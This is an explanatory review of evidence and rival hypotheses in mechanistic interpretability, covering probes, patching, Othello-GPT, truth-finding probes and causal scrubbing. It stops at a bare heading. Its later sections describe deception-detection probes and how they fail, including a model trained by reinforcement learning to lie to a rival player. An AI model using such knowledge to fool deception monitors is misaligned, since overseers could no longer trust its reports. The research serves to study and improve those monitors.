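# Rival hypotheses and overturned claims in mechanistic interpretability

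## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what counts as its rival

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the parameters, and nobody writes the algorithm those parameters implement. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the work as reverse engineering in three steps: researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypotheses. Testing has been the weak step. Sharkey and colleagues write that conflating hypotheses with conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace", and several of the field's best-known explanations changed when someone tested another explanation that fitted the same evidence.

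### The parts of a transformer

Most of the disputed explanations concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Later work largely follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

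Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. A head's output at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and where in the destination vector it puts the copy. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It passes the residual stream through a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model then turns into probabilities. Researchers label a head by layer and number,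 so L0H0 is head 0 in layer 0.

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace what one head adds without changing the other additions in that layer. Much of the field's evidence comes from doing this.

The neurons and heads that engineers build may not be the units in which a network represents things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They proposed that the basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Superposition is one explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. On this hypothesis, which Bereska and Gavves (2024) review in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a network represents more features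 than it has neurons by giving them overlapping, almost perpendicular directions.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Olah and colleagues built their circuits from features and the weights between them. In language models, the components are more often whole attention heads and MLP layers, as in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits.

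### Three kinds of evidence

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a small hypothetical circuit that makes the methods easy to compare. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. Head L0H0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Neuron L1N42, in the next layer, responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".

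A researcher who did not know this might start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. They would collect the activation vectors at the second word of many prompts, label each by whether the first word was "Nobel", train the classifier on some and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that information about the first word had reached the second position, but not that any later layer used it.

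Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the damage. In the toy model, ablating L0H0 lowers the score for "Prize". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) writes A(x) for the component's value on input x. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0, mean ablation with the component's average value over the dataset, and resampling ablation with A(x′), its value on a random other input. The choice of replacement can affect the measured damage, because the new value may add misleading information as well as remove the original.

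Activation patching, or interchange intervention, also replaces an activation, but the new value comes from a run on another input that the researcher chooses. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was involved in processing the landmark. The result concerns only what differs between the two prompts. A component that detects that the sentence names a place would behave the same way in both, so the patch would not reveal it. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find components that track the language.

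The direction of patching also matters. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into a normal one ("noising") tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations that were replaced. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring L0H0 alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only denoised would therefore leave the head out of the circuit, though noising would find it. When either of two heads is enough on its own, noising one at a time misses both because the other still works, but denoising finds them.

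The usual measure of such effects is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong answer, here "Rome" minus "Paris". It cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of all city names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common measures, but they warn that a patch that merely damages the model may increase the difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, and so look like a repair.

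For a whole circuit, researchers report faithfulness, how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under a stated test. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N the full network, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 5, the fully ablated one 1 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 0.75. Definitions vary from paper to paper, and so do aims. Some researchers want the components that help with a task, others every component that affects it, including those that hurt. A circuit that omits the harmful heads can score above 1, which is no sign that it describes the network well.

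### Four claims that are easy to run together

These methods support claims of different strength. For the toy circuit they come out as follows.

| Claim | In the "Nobel Peace" model | Usual evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The vector at "Peace" reveals that "Nobel" came before | A probe | Whether later layers use it |
| The component matters | Without L0H0, the score for "Prize" falls | Ablation or patching | What L0H0 contributes |
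| The component has this role | L0H0 copies the previous word | Patches that vary only that word; the head's weights | How the rest of the network uses the copy |
| The whole computation follows this algorithm | Copy "Nobel" forward, detect the pair, raise "Prize" | Joint tests of every step and connection | Whether other algorithms would pass the same tests |

A claim about the algorithm a model uses goes beyond what a good faithfulness score shows. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by different procedures, so comparing the lists can't tell the programs apart. Even when every step that researchers have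 checked matches, more than one explanation may fit, which is the problem of identifiability.

Published wording often blurs these levels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a model's activations predict when it will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening on them affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that 53.5% of the scored claims used language open to a stronger reading than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. Language models annotated the claims and humans checked a portion, but agreement between models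 was only moderate. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures wording and should not count against the findings. That seems right, because "encodes" is often shorthand for "a probe can read it", though a reader outside the field may not know that.

### Rivals and the tests that separate them

The closest rival to an explanation is the alternative that fits all the reported evidence but describes the mechanism differently. If ablating an attention head hurts performance, that rules out the hypothesis that the head does nothing, but usually not the hypothesis that it matters for another reason. A discriminating test is an experiment for which the explanation and its rival predict different results.

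Heimersheim and Nanda describe two rival explanations of how a component A affects a model's output. A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching either component changes the output in both cases, so ordinary patching cannot distinguish the two explanations. Path patching can, because it lets a change in A reach only one chosen target. If the researcher sends the change directly from A to the output, the output should change only if the second explanation is correct.

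The rival to an explanation of a single neuron is often a different description of what the neuron detects. Olah and colleagues claimed that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves. Photographs that strongly activated these neurons showed curves, but a neuron that responded to any edge or corner might also pass that check. So they drew artificial images and found that the neurons did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. They gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, including that a curve detector with hand-set weights largely mimicked the original. They acknowledged that the neurons might also respond to some other, rare stimulus.

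Interpreting a result often requires a matched control, which is the same measurement made on a random component, label or network of comparable size or, in a patching experiment, with a comparable source prompt that lacks the difference under study. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much an interpretation can depend on such a control. Quirke asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to add and subtract clock times, and looked for attention heads whose removal specifically hurt performance on these prompts. Zeroing the top five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides the probability by about 6.5, but lowered it by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of task. Simple classifiers could identify the kind of task from sets of heads chosen this way, with accuracies from 0.77 to 0.91 in Qwen. Ablating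 the leading head, L0H0, and then restoring its normal activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage.

The evidence so far fits the natural conclusion that L0H0 carries the instruction to add or subtract. It also fits the closest rival hypothesis, that L0H0 carries general context, such as the topic and format of the prompt, without which the model does badly.

Quirke then took L0H0's activation from an addition prompt and patched it into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carries the operation, this should make the answer to the addition problem more likely. It did, by 1.209 nats, which would look like confirmation without a control. But when the patch came from a prompt with the same operation as the target, the score rose by 1.338, so changing the operation added nothing. The head matters, and restoring it repairs the model, but the claim that it carries the operation fails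 this test.

It is less clear how far this generalises. Quirke ran the full set of controls in roughly 8 of 15 model-task combinations, found no clean transfer in any of them, and gives point estimates without complete error bars for this part of the work. It is also unclear what the patching method could have detected. A direction already known to induce a comparison task raised Qwen's success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite. A head might therefore hold the operation and still fail to override a prompt that specifies another one. The experiment removes the support for the role claim but does not prove that no such head exists.

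### How a claim gets revised

A rival explanation can win without the original claim being entirely false. Suppose a paper reported that L0H0 in the toy model "copies the word *Nobel*". Later work could change that claim in four ways.

- **Overturned.** L0H0 contributes nothing to "Prize", and the reported effect came from the ablation itself. The claim was wrong about the very inputs on which the researcher tested it.
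- **Narrowed.** L0H0 does copy "Nobel", but only at the start of a sentence. The finding stands for fewer inputs than its wording implied.
- **Relabelled.** L0H0 matters just as much as the measurements showed, but it passes on the fact that the previous word has a capital letter. The numbers stay and the description changes.
- **Absorbed.** L0H0 copies whatever word came before, and "Nobel" is one instance. This is in fact how Heimersheim and Nanda set up their example, with L0H0 as a "previous token head".

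These differences matter to anyone who has relied on the original result. Absorption keeps every old prediction and adds new ones. After a relabelling, the old interventions still work on the old prompts, but predictions for new prompts change. For example, a capital-letter head should respond to "Paris Peace" much as it does to "Nobel Peace". Because one paper usually makes claims at several levels, a single later experiment can overturn its algorithm, relabel one of its heads and leave its ablation results intact.

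## Probes and their confounds, from 2018

By 2018 researchers were training probes to predict parts of speech, syntax and word meaning from the activations of language models, and they often took high accuracy as evidence of what a model had learned about language. But a probe is also trained, and with enough parameters and labelled examples it can learn to tag parts of speech from any input that identifies the words. A high score may therefore come from the probe's training and reveal little about the language model.

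One check available at the time was to train the same probe on random representations, as Zhang and Bowman did in 2018. This shows how much of the score remains without a trained model, but not how much a probe could memorise from a trained model.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured that capacity directly. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated with 45 tags. They then assigned each distinct word a random tag, with common tags more likely to be chosen, and relabelled every occurrence of the word with that tag. If "dog" drew the tag for a preposition, it counted as a preposition everywhere. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word and store its tag, which it can do only for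 words in its training data.

Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random labels, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They also built a control for a second task, identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each word a rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

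| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

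The linear probe and the large MLP are about equally accurate at tagging parts of speech. But the MLP could also learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encoded parts of speech. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

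The control also cast doubt on a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because a probe can identify the word more easily from it.

That result hints at a weakness in the method. The linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and, by subtraction, 65.2% on the second, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own probing method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. By selectivity, that method would have ranked last among those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description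 Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalizes a probe's complexity as well as its errors, and it avoids the tuning that a selective probe requires.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to the shortcuts a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a given activation will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive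 example above a random negative one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On average, the real probes beat the shuffled controls by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe can't rule out that the rest of the model ignores the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and observing how the model then behaved. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the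 same number of random directions.

Removing information about coarse part-of-speech tags cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.65%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for guessing, yet removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

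Two of these results need qualifying. In that experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.82 points and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.52, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for random directions. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter a little when the word is masked. The result for grammatical dependencies is also less informative than it looks. Deleting them removed 738 directions and reduced accuracy to 7.05%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.31%.

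A common shortcut is to delete only the single direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this fails with a two-number example. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a newly trained probe can read y perfectly from the second. The effect on the model's accuracy depends on which copy the model uses, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether it needs y. Jiang found this pattern in small networks that track bracket depth or the parity of a string of bits. On a bracket task, a retrained probe still scored 1.000 after the deletion, although the model had lost close to a third of its accuracy. Repeating the deletion until no linear probe worked lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of the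 same size lowered it by under 0.03. In one of these models, deleting a single direction had caused only a 0.02% drop. These results apply only to information that a linear probe can read, and deleting information stored nonlinearly is still an open problem.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that became a test case for whether sequence models build an internal picture of the world behind their data. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players trap rows of enemy discs to flip them to their own colour. The model receives a list of moves such as A4 or H6, but never the rules or the board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Removing a quarter of the game tree from training raised that rate to 0.02%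 on unseen games, so memorised transcripts can't explain its accuracy.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 26.7% or more they had on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with at least 25.4% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a form "nonlinear in an essential way".

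*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the obvious rival hypothesis, that the probe computed the board and the model did not. Li and colleagues had evidence against this besides the random network. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Something the probe had found therefore affected which moves the model predicted.

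The remaining claim, about format, lasted only months. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes about 20 hours of work on the weights that Li had released. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) followed with the full paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They kept the linear probe but replaced the black and white labels used by Li and colleagues with labels for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

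Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's disc ("theirs"), and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then m × t. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it fails on colour even if the model represents m linearly. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. The suspicion about the nonlinear probe was partly right, since it was probably converting "mine" and "theirs" into black and white.

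| Test on Othello-GPT (Nanda and colleagues) | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% accuracy at best |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty | 99.6% |
| Flipping a disc, no edit | 2.723 errors per case |
| Flipping a disc, edit through the nonlinear probe | 0.12 |
| Flipping a disc, adding the linear direction | 0.10 |

The edit also became simpler, because adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream flipped a disc as effectively as gradient descent had. Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. That is true of the measurements, since colour isn't linearly readable, but the inference from "no linear probe for these labels" to "no linear representation" was wrong. The new results strengthened the finding that the model represents the board and uses it.

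The finding has held up since. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned closely similar features of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how accurate a probe could be while ignoring flips. Such a probe could get many squares right by recording only who played where, so the paper uses a board on which no disc ever flips as its baseline. The linear mine/theirs probe reaches 0.99 accuracy, which closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

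A person would track the board by updating it after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and this one has eight. They also found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the model's internal board still worked in late games, with 0.112 errors per case, so the model seems to use both the board and some quicker method of finding legal moves.

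One interpretation from 2024 is that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 already hold discs, neuron L1N421 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It doesn't do the same for the equivalent pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes makes mistakes that later layers correct. A compact algorithm might still run alongside such rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues this work by fitting decision trees to neurons. These findings are compatible with a linear board representation, since a collection of local rules can maintain one, but they weaken any suggestion that the model has learned Othello's rules in the general form a person would state.

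### A direction for truth

In Othello the experimenter knows where every disc is. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried the harder problem of finding what a language model treats as true without giving the probe any answers. They relied on truth being logically consistent. If "Yes" is the right answer to a question, then "No" is wrong, and they expected few other features in a language model to behave this way.

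Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each yes-no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

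The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. The loss doesn't determine which side means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Prompting the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The most suggestive experiment put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when prompted directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found information that the model represented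 internally but did not output.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting a property unrelated to truth. For any yes-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can output h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. They also proved that, for a symmetrised version of the loss, any probe can be converted into one that gives an arbitrary set of answers at the same loss.

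These proofs show that such probes exist, but not whether they can be linear or whether training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested both questions by adding distractors to movie reviews. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained each method from 50 random starting points.

The first experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review prompt. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance, while many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard unsupervised methods also identified the word with high accuracy: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means clustering. The second experiment inserted a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the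 review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

A subtler version of the experiment gave no opinion on the text being classified. In the worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic and always mislabelled those about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly classified the company texts correctly, so the failure is less general than the banana experiment suggests.

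Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which will sometimes be truth. Consistent with this view, CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than equally accurate independent methods would. PCA does not use the logic of negation, yet Emmons had calculated from the original data that it was 97–98% as effective as CCS, so most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs.

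They also offered another explanation for their own Alice result, which is rare in this literature. The prompt contains Alice's verdict and ends with the word "positive" or "negative", which forms the contrast pair. A probe that detects only whether the two words match would make the same predictions as one that tracks what Alice thinks. The criticism of CCS holds either way, because neither probe detects the sentiment of the review. But the claim that probes pick up a simulated character's beliefs would need another test.

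Burns had argued in 2022 that some other features may behave like truth, but that there should be few enough to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and these experiments didn't count such features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This can remove a prominent distractor, such as a planted word, but it offers no obvious way to tell what a model knows from what it represents a character as believing.

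### Truth probes with labels

Training a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false constrains it somewhat more than CCS did. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some preprocessing, separates unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. It interprets this as a sign that the model determines truth early on, even when it later gives a wrong answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds preliminary evidence that capable models, unlike weak ones, have consistent truth directions, but cautions that such probes may not measure truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a high correlation with truth can't rule out a proxy. It proposes that a good probe should also abstain on statements that are neither true nor false for the model, and that changing the probe's direction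 in the model should alter the model's verdicts without affecting unrelated words.

Labels help only if the training examples separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on data where those features are misleading. In their main dataset, language models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the basic version, the honest answers come from a default assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe can succeed by recognising the instructions. Another version therefore places both the honest and the false answers after the character's instructions.

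Three further tests each reversed one confound. In the first, examples in the prompt made false answers more likely than true ones. In the second, the character privately held a false belief. In the third, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. The prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rate "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROC for four of the earlier probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B.

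| Training data of the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Obedience reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
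| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements plus instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956 there but 0.000 when the character's belief was reversed. This suggests that many of these probes had learned to detect something closer to whether the model is following instructions than to whether a statement is true.

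The new probe's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because von Klinski and colleagues chose its training data to break these same associations. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, although there too the true answer was unlikely and contrary to the instructions. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same instructions. The results also depend on the study's definition of a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails under this definition, though it may still measure something real.

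*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reaches nearly the same rival hypothesis using a game simple enough to analyse exactly. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival player. A probe trained only on ally conversations can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the task prescribes, because the two are the same in every example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with the rival player the two are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 1 − a.

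Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied in every test conversation with the rival player. On those conversations, a probe trained on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on truth, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore linearly readable, although the first probe's score might suggest that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

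Retraining the probe for each condition can itself cause a false alarm. On one variant of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe and one carried over from another variant both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with the ally. On the same data from conversations with the rival player, the new probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. A researcher who saw only the 0.080 might have reported that the new instructions made the model conceal the truth.

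Jayabahu doesn't show that perfect aliasing explains the failures of deception probes reported elsewhere. The game also puts the secret bit in the prompt, so the successful probe may be detecting a leftover copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit, but none of the trained or instructed models deceived reliably enough to run the test.

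## Causal scrubbing and the induction-head account, from 2022

The standard account of induction heads, unlike a probing result, describes an algorithm step by step. This made it an early test case for causal scrubbing, which checks all the steps of an explanation together.

### The match-and-copy account

An induction head continues repeated text. If a story has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs. Durs", a model with such a head predicts "ley". More generally, after a sequence A B … A, the head raises the logit of B, even if A and B are random tokens. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs.

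The account depends on how a head chooses where to attend. The weight Aᵢⱼ reflects how well a query vector, which the head computes from the residual stream at position i, matches a key vector, which it computes from the stream at position j. The value is the information that the head then copies from position j. If the tokens of the name are "D", "urs" and "ley", the standard account has three steps:

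1. In layer 0, a previous-token head copies "urs" forward to the position of the first "ley".
2. In layer 1, the induction head forms a query from the second "urs". This matches the key at "ley", which contains the copied "urs", so the head attends to "ley".
3. The head copies "ley" and raises its logit as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at "ley" contains nothing about the token before it.

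Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, hypothesized that induction heads not only repeat names but also supply most of the in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its parameters. The hypothesis included "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. The loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next, so a large difference means the extra context helped.

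Olsson and colleagues got much of their evidence by tracking 34 transformers during training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, but they improved too when the architecture was altered so that each key could include the previous token's key. The researchers also ablated individual heads in small models and found that, in those without MLPs, almost all of the loss difference seemed to come from induction heads.

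The evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning was weaker for large models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated it medium and correlational, and warned about confounds. The paper reported induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that also translated between languages or matched abstract patterns, but it included no ablations of heads in its full-scale models.

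### Causal scrubbing as an algorithm

The ablations by Olsson and colleagues left open whether induction heads get their information in the way the three steps describe. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a general way to test such descriptions. Its researchers convert an explanation into a list of replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and then make all of them at once:

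1. Draw the model as a graph whose nodes are computations, ending with the loss. Draw the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and map each of its nodes to the part of the model that supposedly performs that step.
2. Choose a reference input from the dataset. Its correct answer will be used to score the model's output.
3. Work backwards from the output. If the hypothesis assigns a meaning to an activation, pick a random input for which that meaning has the same value, and take the activation from there. Repeat this step for everything that feeds into the activation. If the hypothesis leaves an activation out, take it from any random input.
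4. Compute the loss, and average it over many reference inputs.

For example, suppose a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of them is, and the third number is irrelevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds both times, so its activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. B's activations can't be swapped, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. D's can, because at least one check succeeds on each input.

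Resampling suits this purpose because it replaces each activation with one the component produces on other inputs. The activations keep their usual range and variety, and lose only their connection to the reference input.

The score is the loss recovered:

R = (L₀ − L_s) / (L₀ − L_m)

where L_m is the loss of the intact model, L_s the loss after scrubbing, and L₀ the loss in a baseline condition that destroys the behaviour. R is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if it does as much harm as the baseline. It can also be negative or exceed 100%.

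### Thirty-five per cent

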